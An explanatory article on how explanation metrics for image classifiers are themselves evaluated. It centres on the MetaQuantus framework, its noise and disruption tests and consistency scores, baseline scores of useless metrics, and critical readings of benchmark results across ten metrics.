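# Testing explanation metrics: stability under noise, reaction to disruption, and random explainers as reference points

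## Why explanation metrics need tests of their own

Explainable AI is research that tries to show why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Researchers have built many explainers, which are procedures that take a model and one of its outputs and return an explanation. Two explainers often return different explanations of the same output, so researchers choose between them using explanation metrics, functions that score an explanation's quality numerically. A metric can itself be faulty, and there is usually no correct explanation to check it against. Meta-evaluation tests the metrics themselves.

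### Attributions and the metrics that score them

Most of this research concerns attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a list of numbers that divides the credit or blame for one prediction among the input's features.

An image classifier might give a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.90 for the class "dog". Suppose the photograph is divided into four patches: head, legs, grass and sky. Painting all four grey lowers the probability to 0.10. An explainer might then attribute 0.50 to the head, 0.20 to the legs, 0.10 to the grass and 0 to the sky. These numbers add up to 0.80, the difference in probability between the original photograph and the grey one. Only some explainers guarantee this. In practice, the features are usually single pixels, and the attribution is shown as a heatmap over the image.

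Pixel-flipping, one of the earliest metrics for attributions, is based on the idea that removing the important parts of an input should damage the prediction. It removes features one at a time, from highest to lowest attribution, and records the model's output after each removal. For the dog, suppose the probability goes from 0.90 to 0.40 when the head is removed, then to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 after the next three removals. The score is the area under the curve through these values. Averaging each neighbouring pair of values and giving each step a weight of one quarter yields 0.30.

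Suppose a second explainer ranks the sky first, then the grass, the legs and the head. Removing the patches in that order gives predictions of 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.10, and an area of 0.70. A lower area is better because the prediction should drop sharply early on if the ranking is right. Pixel-flipping therefore favours the first explainer.

Even this simple procedure requires a choice, because a removed pixel has to be replaced with something. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) suggests setting it to zero or a random value. The experiments in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) instead use a simple inpainting algorithm, to avoid adding visual artefacts that could themselves disturb the model.

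Pixel-flipping tests one quality among several that people want from an explanation. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, present MetaQuantus, a framework for testing explanation metrics, which they call "quality estimators". They apply it to five families:

- Faithfulness metrics measure how closely an explanation matches what actually drives the model's output. Pixel-flipping belongs here.
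- Robustness metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly; less is better.
- Localisation metrics measure how far the attribution falls on the object in the image, using an outline or box that marks where the object is.
- Randomisation metrics measure whether an explanation changes, as it should, when someone scrambles the model's weights or asks about a different class.
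- Complexity metrics measure how concise an explanation is, for instance whether a few features carry most of the attribution.

They leave out a sixth family, which checks whether explanations obey certain axioms, because the results of such checks are ambiguous. Robustness in this list is a property of explanations, whereas meta-evaluation examines whether a metric's own score is stable.

In *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of automatic metrics for explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that had proposed a new metric or a variant of one, and sorted them into 41 groups. Their last database search was in January 2025, so the count misses newer work. Eighteen of the groups aim directly at faithfulness, and the group of metrics that remove features in order of importance, as pixel-flipping does, includes 75 publications. Dembinsky and colleagues observe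 that few metrics come with any threshold for a good score. A researcher who gets 0.30 from pixel-flipping can compare it with another explainer's 0.70, but has little basis for calling 0.30 good.

### When faithfulness metrics disagree

These metrics are therefore mainly used to compare explainers, and the comparison fails if the metrics rank the explainers differently. Hedström and colleagues open with such a case. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds and applied three explainers to it. Gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up these responses along a path from a neutral reference image to the real one. GradCAM uses the gradients in the network's last convolutional layer.

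They scored the results with two faithfulness metrics, pixel-flipping and Faithfulness Correlation. Faithfulness Correlation replaces randomly chosen sets of pixels with a baseline value and measures how well the drop in the model's output correlates with the total attribution of the replaced pixels. One metric ranked Gradient first among the three explainers, and the other ranked it last. Someone who had used only one of them would have had a clear ranking and no sign of the disagreement.

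Small changes to a single metric can also reorder the explainers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared four explainers on a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, using a close relative of the pixel-flipping score. Gradient⊙input ranked first when they replaced pixels with the dataset's average value, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours. The ranking reversed when they removed the least important pixels first, a test in which a good attribution should make the prediction fall slowly. These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues offer them as proof only that such metrics can be inconsistent.

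Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that two metrics can conflict without either being broken. In their analysis, a faithfulness metric involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into one number. Metrics that differ in these choices measure different things. Faithfulness Correlation measures whether the sizes of the attributions track the sizes of the changes in output. Pixel-flipping metrics measure whether disturbing the top-ranked features changes the output. An attribution that ranks features correctly but gives them the wrong sizes can do well on pixel-flipping metrics and badly on Faithfulness Correlation.

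They back this up with a made-up four-feature model that scores 20 when all the features are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Removing features 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19, because each can largely stand in for the other. They then score three attributions with three published metrics. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the value attributed to each feature and the drop in score when that feature is removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only the two top-ranked features remain. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two features are removed.

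| Attribution for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different attribution first, and none of these rankings is wrong. The first attribution gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, but it does not show that features 3 and 4 back each other up. Shanklin and colleagues propose asking which metric fits the explanation's intended use.

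Their argument shows that a conflict between metrics does not prove that one is faulty, but any given metric may still have faults. Some conflicts are also hard to classify. For example, the choice of replacement value reordered the explainers for Tomsett and colleagues, and the argument leaves open whether that choice legitimately changes the question or introduces an error in measuring the answer. Comparing metrics with one another cannot settle this, so each metric needs its own test.

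### The missing true explanation

Explanation metrics try to measure something that nobody can observe directly, so their scores can't simply be compared with the truth. Psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, has the same problem, and the vocabulary for discussing it comes from there. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) gives the two standard terms. Validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and reliability is the consistency of its results. A metric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability does not guarantee validity.

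Checking a metric's validity directly would require the true explanation of a model's output, which nobody has for neural networks. As Hedström and colleagues explain, a researcher can check a classifier's prediction against the test image's label, but an explanation has no such label because the network is too complex for anyone to determine how much each pixel mattered. The metric takes this explanation as its input, so its score cannot be checked either. If pixel-flipping gives an attribution a score of 0.30, there is no independent value to compare it with.

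Researchers have tried to find substitutes for the missing truth. The most popular of the 41 groups in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 publications, uses datasets in which people have marked the relevant features or built them in. But a model may not use the features people expect. If the classifier in the earlier example had learned to recognise dogs by the grass they stand on, an accurate heatmap would highlight the grass and score badly against a human outline of the dog. Hedström and colleagues make the same point about artificial datasets with known features, arguing that only perfect knowledge of the model would give true labels for its explanations.

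Fresz and colleagues use mosaics of four images, two from the target class and two from other classes, and count attribution as correct when it falls on the target-class images. They acknowledge that this only approximates the truth, and the approximation holds only if the model can tell the classes apart. Tomsett and colleagues tried generating images by explicit rules to derive true attributions. This required very simple models, and the results did not resemble those from more complex ones.

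Inspecting heatmaps by eye can't reliably show whether an explainer is correct. When a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a picture, the explainer may have failed, or it may have accurately exposed a flaw in the model. A heatmap can also look sensible when the model and the explainer are both wrong.

### What researchers can check without it

A metric's reliability can be tested without knowing the true explanation. An experimenter can change the input or the model by a known amount, hold everything else fixed, and observe what happens to the metric's score. Hedström and colleagues call a perturbation minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes.

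We can say in advance how a sound metric should respond to each kind of change. Under minor perturbation, its scores and its ranking of explainers should stay much the same, which is called noise resilience. If the noise added to the dog photograph is too faint to affect the classification, the first explainer should still score about 0.30 and still beat the second. Under disruptive perturbation, the scores should get worse. If the noise is so heavy that the model no longer outputs "dog", an explanation of "dog" should score worse than it did before. Hedström and colleagues call this adversary reactivity, or reactivity for short.

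A metric needs to meet both expectations. One that returned 0.5 for every explanation would be perfectly stable but useless, and only testing its reaction to disruption would reveal this. If a metric returned random numbers, its scores would change under disruption, but also under noise that should make no difference.

The requirement that a metric react to disruption is more debatable than the requirement that it stay stable under noise. An explainer might describe a badly disrupted model accurately, and a good faithfulness metric should then still score it well. Hedström and colleagues partly concede this. They acknowledge that nobody can verify how explainers behave under disruption, and they do not expect real metrics to score worse after disruption in every case.

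One way around this difficulty is to leave the input and the model alone and replace the explanation with one that is bad by construction. We don't need the true attribution for the dog photograph to know that four random numbers are a poor substitute. The idea is nearly as old as pixel-flipping. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) compares removing pixels from highest to lowest score, in random order, and from lowest to highest. On average, the prediction fell fastest when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, as it should if both the attributions and the test are sound.

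Other metrics have done worse with a known-bad explanation. Tomsett and colleagues included an edge detector among their explainers, a filter that traces outlines in a photograph and does not use the model. Its heatmaps look much like real ones but contain no information about why the network chose a class. On a metric that removes the least important pixels first, the edge detector was among the best-scoring explainers, ahead of SHAP and gradient⊙input. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this partly to the images. An edge detector gives low importance to large blocks of flat colour, and replacing those blocks with the average value removes little that the network needs.

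## How MetaQuantus tests a metric

MetaQuantus tests a metric by adding noise to the input or the model, then regenerating and rescoring the explanations. The explainers and the metric's settings stay fixed. Four values between 0 and 1 measure how stable the scores are under weak noise and how consistently they worsen under strong noise. The average of these four values is the meta-consistency score (MC). Hedström and colleagues compare this process to testing software for vulnerabilities before release.

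MetaQuantus disturbs only the input and the model, because the model's prediction then shows how strong the disturbance was. There is no comparable check for changes made directly to an explanation.

### Minor and disruptive noise

Write ŷ for the model's prediction before the noise and y′ for its prediction afterwards. The perturbation is minor if

‖ŷ − y′‖ ≤ ε

and disruptive if the difference is larger than ε, where ε is a number much smaller than 1. A classifier's predictions are class labels, which we can number 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two labels are either equal or at least 1 apart, so the exact value of ε does not matter and only a change of label counts as disruptive.

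When a classifier gives one image several labels, Hedström and colleagues compare the whole list of labels before and after the perturbation, and a single changed label makes the perturbation disruptive. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, applied MetaQuantus to satellite and aerial images, which often show several kinds of land at once, to find out which of ten metrics were reliable enough for choosing among five explainers. If noise removes the label "water" from such an image but leaves "urban land" in place, this whole-list definition counts the noise as disruptive, even though an explanation of "urban land" has no obvious reason to get worse.

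For models that predict a quantity, such as a price, someone would have to decide how large a change counts as disruptive, which Hedström and colleagues leave to future work.

Even for ordinary classifiers, the predicted label is a crude measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Suppose noise cuts the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.35, with every other class lower still. Because the label is the same, the noise counts as minor and the metric should return much the same score. But the model now behaves quite differently, and a faithfulness metric's score could reasonably change. Pixel-flipping, for instance, would start its curve at 0.35 instead of 0.90. Conversely, if the model gives a photograph 0.51 for "dog" and 0.49 for "cat", an invisible change can flip the label, and the metric is then penalized if its score hardly changes.

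Hedström and colleagues discuss noise deliberately crafted to be as strong as possible without changing the label, or as weak as possible while changing it. They set this aside because attacking a tool meant to help its own user would serve no purpose. But borderline images can cause these problems without an attacker. Very weak noise makes the first problem rare but does not help with the second.

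### The two perturbation tests

The Input Perturbation Test adds a separate random number to each pixel, drawn uniformly from a given range. Hedström and colleagues suggest a range of −0.001 to 0.001 for minor noise and 0 to 1 for disruptive noise. The disruptive noise is never negative, so it also raises pixel values by 0.5 on average.

The Model Perturbation Test multiplies each weight in the network by its own random number, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on 1, and leaves the image unchanged. The suggested spread for minor noise is 0.001, so a weight of 0.5 typically ends up within 0.0005 of its old value. The suggested spread for disruptive noise is 2.0. If that is a standard deviation, about 31% of the multipliers are negative, and the weights they apply to change sign.

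Users have to adjust these values to their data and model. Hedström's *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024* (2024), a notebook that teaches the released software, keeps the minor noise at 0.001 but sets the disruptive noise to 0.5 for weights and 3.0 for inputs. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 2% of the weights change sign. What counts as disruptive can therefore differ a great deal between studies, and so can the resulting scores. The software's *MetaQuantus* page on the Python Package Index (PyPI) warns that results may vary slightly with the random seed and other settings, but says the overall trends should hold.

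Because the noise is random, MetaQuantus repeats each perturbation K times. The main experiments use K = 5 and run the whole procedure three times. One benchmark applies three explainers to 206 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. With two tests at two noise strengths, each metric requires about 37,000 perturbed scores (206 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3), and each score needs a new explanation.

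### Intra-consistency: have the scores shifted?

Intra-consistency (IAC) compares a metric's scores before and after the noise. Let q be the list of scores for N images before the noise, and q′ₖ the list after the k-th repetition. Then

IAC = (1/K) × Σₖ d(q, q′ₖ)

where d is the p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. In plain words, the p-value is the probability of seeing a shift at least as lopsided as the observed one if the noise had no systematic effect.

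The test compares the two scores of each image. For example, the scores of five photographs might change by −0.04, +0.01, −0.03, −0.05 and −0.02. The test ranks these changes by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest. The single increase has rank 1, and the ranks of the four decreases add up to 14. If the noise had no systematic effect, each change would be as likely to go up as down, so all 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Four of these patterns are at least this lopsided, so the p-value is 4/32, or 0.125.

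Hedström and colleagues chose this test because raw scores differ in scale between metrics and often mean little on their own. The test uses only the ranks of the changes and assumes little about how the scores are distributed.

A high p-value is good after minor noise, because it suggests that the scores have not shifted, but after disruption a low p-value is good. MetaQuantus therefore uses 1 − IAC for disruption, so that higher is always better. For example, an average p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.98.

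### Inter-consistency: do the explainers keep their places?

Inter-consistency (IEC) involves several explainers. For N images and L explainers,

IEC = (1/(N × L)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ

where Uᵢⱼ is 1 if the metric passes on image i with explainer j, and 0 if it fails. MetaQuantus averages the scores over the K repetitions before this step. The condition for passing depends on the noise:

- After minor noise, the metric passes if explainer j has the same rank among the L explainers on image i as it had before.
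- After disruption, the metric passes if explainer j's score on image i is worse than it was before. That means lower for a metric where high scores are good, and higher for a metric where low scores are good.

After disruption the model predicts a different class, but the explainers still explain the class that it predicted originally.

The meta-consistency score is the plain average of the four results:

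MC = (IAC after minor noise + reversed IAC after disruption + IEC after minor noise + IEC after disruption) / 4

Each of the two perturbation tests produces its own MC, and Hedström and colleagues average the two for an overall figure.

### An example with three explainers

Suppose a metric scores three explainers at 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66 on one image, where higher is better. Hedström and colleagues use these scores to illustrate ranking. The other numbers here are invented.

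| | Explainer A | Explainer B | Explainer C | IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the noise | 0.76 (2nd) | 0.86 (1st) | 0.66 (3rd) | |
| After minor noise | 0.79 (1st) | 0.78 (2nd) | 0.66 (3rd) | 1/3 |
| After disruption | 0.40 (worse) | 0.90 (better) | 0.30 (worse) | 2/3 |

After minor noise, A and B swap places and only C keeps its rank, so IEC is 1/3. After disruption, the scores of A and C fall and B's rises, so IEC is 2/3. Suppose the scores over all the images give an average p-value of 0.50 after minor noise and 0.02 after disruption. The IAC values are then 0.50 and 0.98, and

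MC = (0.50 + 0.98 + 0.33 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.62

Under minor noise, if two of three explainers swap places, the metric loses two thirds of the marks for that image, however close their scores were. The loss would have been the same if A and B had started at 0.760 and 0.761. Including two nearly identical explainers is therefore likely to lower a metric's score.

Hedström and colleagues accept that MC depends to some extent on which explainers are included. They recalculated it with various sets of two, three and four explainers. Because the error bars of different metrics mostly did not overlap, they concluded that the choice of explainers has limited influence.

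Averaging over the K repetitions before ranking makes the rule more lenient. If noise makes a metric's scores vary randomly, an average of five will vary less than a single score, so the ranking will look steadier. Someone who scores each explanation only once would see more swaps than IEC measures.

### Two metrics built to fail

Hedström and colleagues checked the framework on two fake metrics that ignore the model, the input and the explanation. The constant metric returns the same set of random scores between 0 and 1 after every perturbation. The random-number metric draws new scores each time, from bell curves centred between −100,000 and −1 before the perturbation and between 0 and 1 after it.

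The constant metric scored 1 on both IAC and IEC after minor noise and 0 on both after disruption, so its MC is 0.5. The random-number metric had an IAC of about 0.015 and an IEC of about 0.25 after minor noise. After disruption, its IAC and IEC were about 0.98 and 0. Its MC is about 0.31. Both perturbation tests gave almost the same values.

These results confirm that a metric must be tested under both minor and disruptive noise, since the constant metric would look perfect under minor noise alone. Hedström and colleagues conclude that a metric whose scores are unrelated to the model or the explanation will fail at least one of the two tests.

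The random-number metric gets 0.25 after minor noise by chance. A random ranking of L explainers puts any given one back in its old place with probability 1/L, and here L is four. The metric gets 0 after disruption because it is built so that scores after the disruption are always higher than those before it, so none can fall. If the two score ranges were swapped, every score would fall, IEC after disruption would be 1, and MC would rise to about 0.56, even though the metric would be just as useless.

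### How much a useless metric can score

A metric that ignored its inputs would produce random scores with the same distribution before and after noise was added. Its p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so both IAC values would average about 0.5. Half of its scores would fall after disruption by chance, so IEC after disruption would also average 0.5. IEC after minor noise would average 1/L, where L is the number of explainers. With four explainers, MC would average about 0.44.

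| Useless metric, four explainers | IAC, minor | IAC, disruptive (reversed) | IEC, minor | IEC, disruptive | MC | Origin of the four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores every time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Hedström and colleagues |
| Random scores, higher after noise | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.31 | Hedström and colleagues |
| Random scores, lower after noise | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.56 | Calculated from the formulas |
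| Random scores, no change in distribution | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Calculated from the formulas |

Worthless metrics therefore get an MC of around 0.5, even though the scale runs from 0 to 1. This matters when interpreting the scores of the ten real metrics in the ImageNet benchmark, whose overall MCs lie between 0.48 and 0.70. The four parts are also more informative than their average, because an MC of 0.5 can come from a metric that never reacts to anything or from one that does moderately well on all four measures.

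Chance agreement also depends on the number of explainers. Hedström and colleagues use three explainers on ImageNet and six on three datasets of smaller images, so random ranking yields an IEC of 0.33 on ImageNet and 0.17 on the others. This difference alone makes the MC of a metric that ranks explainers at random about 0.04 higher on ImageNet than on the other datasets.

MetaQuantus does not subtract this chance level. A simple correction would be (IEC − 1/L) / (1 − 1/L), which is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect agreement. In the example with explainers A, B and C, IEC after minor noise was 1/3, the chance level, so the corrected value would be 0.

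### What the p-values measure

IAC after minor noise is meant to show whether a metric's scores are stable. A p-value is an awkward way to measure this because of how the Wilcoxon test works.

Random variation in a metric's scores lowers its MC even when the variation is harmless. Faithfulness Correlation, for example, picks sets of pixels at random, so its scores differ a little from run to run even without added noise. If the minor noise has no systematic effect on such a metric, the p-values average about 0.5. Only scores that do not change at all, like those of the constant metric, reliably give 1. A metric that varies in this way but does everything else perfectly would have an MC of about 0.88, because one of its four parts would be about 0.5.

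A tiny change in the same direction on every image lowers the stability score far more. Suppose that minor noise lowers a metric's score by 0.0001 on each of ten images. The chance of all ten changes having the same sign is only 2 in 1,024, so the p-value is about 0.002. No user would notice the change, yet the metric scores almost zero for stability. The size of the changes doesn't matter, because the test uses only their ranks.

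IAC can miss large changes that cancel out. If the score rises by 0.3 on five images and falls by 0.3 on the other five, the ranks on the two sides balance and the p-value is 1. The metric then gets the best possible result, although its score changed substantially on every image. IAC therefore measures whether scores drift in one direction, which is only part of what a user means by stability. IEC would detect these changes only if they altered the order of the explainers.

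The p-value also depends on the number of images. If the average change is a tenth of the standard deviation of the changes, the test gives a p-value of about 0.5 with 50 images and about 0.002 with 1,024. Hedström and colleagues use 1,024 images of handwritten digits, 1,024 of clothing and 206 from ImageNet, in batches of 50. The same small drift can therefore look like stability on ImageNet and like a failure on the digits. After disruption, more images instead make it easier to get a high score.

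Hedström and colleagues read high p-values as a sign that two sets of scores are similarly distributed, but the test can't support that conclusion. In a small sample, a high p-value may mean only that there is too little data to detect a shift.

### Why disrupted scores are supposed to fall

After minor noise, IEC measures whether the ranking of explainers stays the same. After disruption, Hedström and colleagues instead compare each explainer's score with its own earlier score, because strong noise could lower all the scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

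To justify expecting lower scores after disruption, they imagine an ideal metric that measures an explainer's true quality. They assume that this quality hardly varies, so the undisturbed score is already close to the best the explainer can achieve, and any change caused by disruption must lower it. They admit that real scores vary more and that the assumption "might not always hold", so they do not expect IEC after disruption to come close to 1.

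The argument also depends on the undisturbed explanation having some quality to lose. A random explainer's explanations are equally uninformative before and after the noise, so a perfect metric would give them about the same poor score both times, and chance would decide which was lower. With two good explainers and one random one, a perfect metric's expected IEC after disruption would be at most about 0.83, even though it scored the random explainer correctly.

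A metric can also pass the disruption test when its score barely changes. If the score fell from 0.760 to 0.759 on every image, IEC would be 1 and the reversed IAC would be close to 1, just as if the score had fallen to 0. Neither measure reflects how far a score falls. Such a metric might separate good explanations from ruined ones too weakly to be useful.

This affects how to read later work that relies on MC, such as *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025), which uses it to test whether a modified way of scoring explanations is more reliable than the original metrics. The largest gain was for pixel-flipping, in IEC after disruption, and the paper presents this as a clear improvement in telling meaningful inputs and models from random ones. Given the formula, the gain shows only that more of the scores got worse after disruption.

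### A reliable metric that ignores the explanation

The fake metrics of Hedström and colleagues use neither the model nor the explanation. A metric that uses the model but not the explanation is much harder to detect. An example is a metric that returns the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, whatever the explanation.

Minor noise would raise this probability on some images and lower it on others, giving an IAC of about 0.5 if there was no overall drift. All the explainers would tie on every image. If the software always broke ties the same way, their ranking would never change, and IEC would be 1. Disruptive noise by definition makes the model predict another class, so the probability of the original class would almost always fall. Both measures after disruption would be close to 1, and MC would be about 0.88. That is well above the overall figure of any real metric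 in the ImageNet benchmark, even though this metric cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

This calculation follows from the definitions, so the point holds even if nobody builds such a metric. MetaQuantus favors metrics whose scores respond to the state of the model and the input. It never tests a metric on a bad explanation of an intact model and input. Comparing real explanations with random ones would reveal the problem with the probability metric, because both would get the same score.

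Hedström and colleagues test only reliability and say that how to assess validity is an open question. They also warn that people may misuse the tests or misread the results, and ask readers to judge each result within its own experimental setting.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, object to the approach itself, which they call axiomatic because it sets conditions that a good metric should satisfy and then checks whether real metrics satisfy them. Anyone who rejects the conditions can reject the results. They add that MetaQuantus produced no clear conclusions about the two robustness metrics it covered, and they prefer to test metrics on cases where the right score is known in advance.

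Such cases have to be very simple, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept this limitation. Their tests can show that a metric is faulty, because a metric that fails on an easy case can't be trusted on a hard one, but a metric that passes may still fail on real models.

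## What MetaQuantus found in ten image metrics

Hedström and colleagues ran both perturbation tests on ten published metrics, two from each of the five families. Averaged over the two tests, the meta-consistency scores range from 0.480 to 0.741, out of a maximum of 1. Worthless metrics can score about 0.5, so the four values behind each average are more informative than the average itself.

### The benchmark

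Hedström and colleagues used images from four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), fMNIST (small pictures of clothing), cMNIST (digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds) and ImageNet (ordinary photographs). They trained LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, to accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 87% on fMNIST, and a larger network, a ResNet-9, to 98% on cMNIST. For ImageNet they used a pretrained ResNet-18.

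They applied six explainers to the three collections of small images. Gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM appeared in the disagreement described earlier. Saliency normally takes the absolute value of each pixel's gradient. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how far the prediction falls. GradientSHAP averages gradients over random points between the image and a set of reference images. On ImageNet they used only Saliency, GradientSHAP and Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

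The table gives each metric's MC, averaged over the input test and the model test.

| Family | Metric | What it measures | ImageNet | MNIST | fMNIST | cMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Pixel-Flipping | How fast the prediction drops as the top-ranked pixels go | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness Correlation | How well attributions match drops in output for random sets of pixels | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.530 | 0.562 |
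| Robustness | Local Lipschitz Estimate | Largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the image | 0.615 | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.697 |
| Robustness | Max-Sensitivity | Largest change in the explanation among slightly noisy copies of the image | 0.610 | 0.649 | 0.639 | 0.637 |
| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomisation Test | Similarity of explanations before and after randomising the model's weights | 0.697 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.657 |
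| Randomisation | Random Logit | Similarity of explanations for the predicted class and for a random other class | 0.604 | 0.666 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Localisation | Pointing-Game | Whether the top-ranked pixel lies inside the object's box | 0.537 | 0.586 | 0.583 | 0.687 |
| Localisation | Relevance Mass Accuracy | Share of the attribution inside the object's box | 0.580 | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.621 |
| Complexity | Sparseness | How unevenly the attribution is spread (Gini index) | 0.636 | 0.558 | 0.536 | 0.616 |
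| Complexity | Complexity | How evenly the attribution is spread (entropy) | 0.562 | 0.521 | 0.516 | 0.541 |

The published fMNIST average for Pixel-Flipping is 0.530, which does not match the two results it should average. The table uses the recalculated value.

Hedström and colleagues conclude that localisation metrics react weakly to disruption, faithfulness metrics rank explainers inconsistently, and the robustness and randomisation families perform best. The family averages over the four datasets are 0.66 for robustness, 0.65 for randomisation, 0.59 for localisation, 0.58 for faithfulness and 0.56 for complexity.

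A metric family's average score doesn't reliably predict how a single metric in it performs. On ImageNet, Pixel-Flipping ties for first with the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, although its family, faithfulness, scores poorly on average. The other faithfulness metric, Faithfulness Correlation, comes last.

The benchmark's stated purpose is to help people choose a metric within a family, but the same metric scores higher on every dataset in only three of the five families. Those metrics are Sparseness, Pixel-Flipping and Local Lipschitz Estimate, although the last leads by only 0.005 on ImageNet, where its standard deviation is 0.071. In the other two families, Relevance Mass Accuracy and the Model Parameter Randomisation Test score higher on ImageNet but lower on the other three datasets. Hedström and colleagues call the comparison generally consistent across datasets, but they acknowledge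 that these two families vary more.

### Faithfulness metrics and the order of the explainers

The next table sets the component scores of some real metrics beside those of two useless ones.

| Metric, dataset and test | IAC, minor | IAC, disruptive (reversed) | IEC, minor | IEC, disruptive | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation, ImageNet, input | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
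| Random scores, three explainers (calculated) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Pointing-Game, MNIST, model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Same scores every time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Complexity, MNIST, input | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Max-Sensitivity, ImageNet, model | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Pixel-Flipping, ImageNet, model | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

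On ImageNet, Faithfulness Correlation performs almost exactly like a metric that returns random scores. With three explainers, an explainer keeps its rank after minor noise 34% of the time in the input test and 33% in the model test, compared with 33% by chance. With six explainers, the rate is about 19%, compared with 17% by chance.

The metric reacts less poorly to disruption on the other datasets. On MNIST, the reversed IAC after disruption is about 0.90, and 58% to 59% of the scores get worse. So its scores reflect something about the state of the model and the image, but very little about which explainer is better on a given image.

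Hedström and colleagues link the unstable rankings to the known sensitivity of faithfulness metrics to their settings, such as the replacement colour. But the settings stay fixed throughout the test, so changes in them can't explain why the explainers' order changes. Randomness within the metrics is a likelier cause. Both faithfulness metrics in this benchmark replace removed pixels with random colours, and Faithfulness Correlation also chooses the pixels at random. MetaQuantus doesn't include a control run without added noise, which would show how much the rankings change anyway.

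The ranking measure, IEC, is also stricter than most uses of these metrics. It checks the order of the explainers on each image, while researchers usually compare averages over hundreds of images. Those averages may be steady even if the order on a single image is close to random. Faithfulness Correlation's result is therefore strong evidence against using it to choose an explanation for one image, but weaker evidence against using it on a whole dataset.

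Pixel-Flipping does better on ImageNet, where explainers keep their rank 71% to 72% of the time, than on the other three datasets, where six explainers keep theirs 29% to 33% of the time. After correcting for chance, the score falls from about 0.57 on ImageNet to between 0.14 and 0.20 elsewhere. The larger number of explainers doesn't fully explain the drop, because the robustness metrics reach 0.55 to 0.78 on the same three datasets. The drop may be partly due to Hedström and colleagues keeping the signs of all attributions. Saliency usually drops the sign, and without that step it is the same as Gradient. If the two were identical here, any metric with a random component would swap them about half the time.

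Despite these results, Hedström and colleagues advise against dropping faithfulness metrics. Complexity metrics are simple and well defined, but they do not measure how an explanation relates to the model. The researchers recommend using several families of metrics together, since an explainer may improve on one quality by getting worse on another.

### Localisation metrics and the size of the box

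Under model perturbation on MNIST, Pointing-Game gets the same four scores as the constant metric (1, 0, 1 and 0). Heavily disrupting the network's weights did not worsen the Pointing-Game score on any of the 1,024 images with any of the six explainers. The results are identical on fMNIST and nearly identical on cMNIST.

Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the mask, their name for the object's outline or box. If the box takes up much of the image, a heatmap can score well whatever its quality. In MNIST and fMNIST, the boxes cover about 35% of the image on average and up to 64%. In cMNIST they cover 25%.

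The cMNIST results partly support this. In the input test, 53% of Pointing-Game scores get worse after disruption on cMNIST, compared with 11% on MNIST and 8% on fMNIST. The reversed IAC rises from about 0.6 to 1.000. Relevance Mass Accuracy improves in the same way.

Box size does not explain the results of the model test. Pointing-Game's MC in that test is 0.502 on cMNIST and 0.500 on MNIST, so the smaller box made no difference. A box covering 35% of the image also can't explain why no score fell. If disrupting the weights had scattered the attributions at random, the top pixel would have landed outside such a box about 65% of the time. On MNIST, the strokes of the digit may attract the highest attribution whatever the weights are, because everything else is black, but this would not explain the result on cMNIST, which has photographs in the background. cMNIST also uses a different network,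 so even the improvement in the input test has more than one possible cause.

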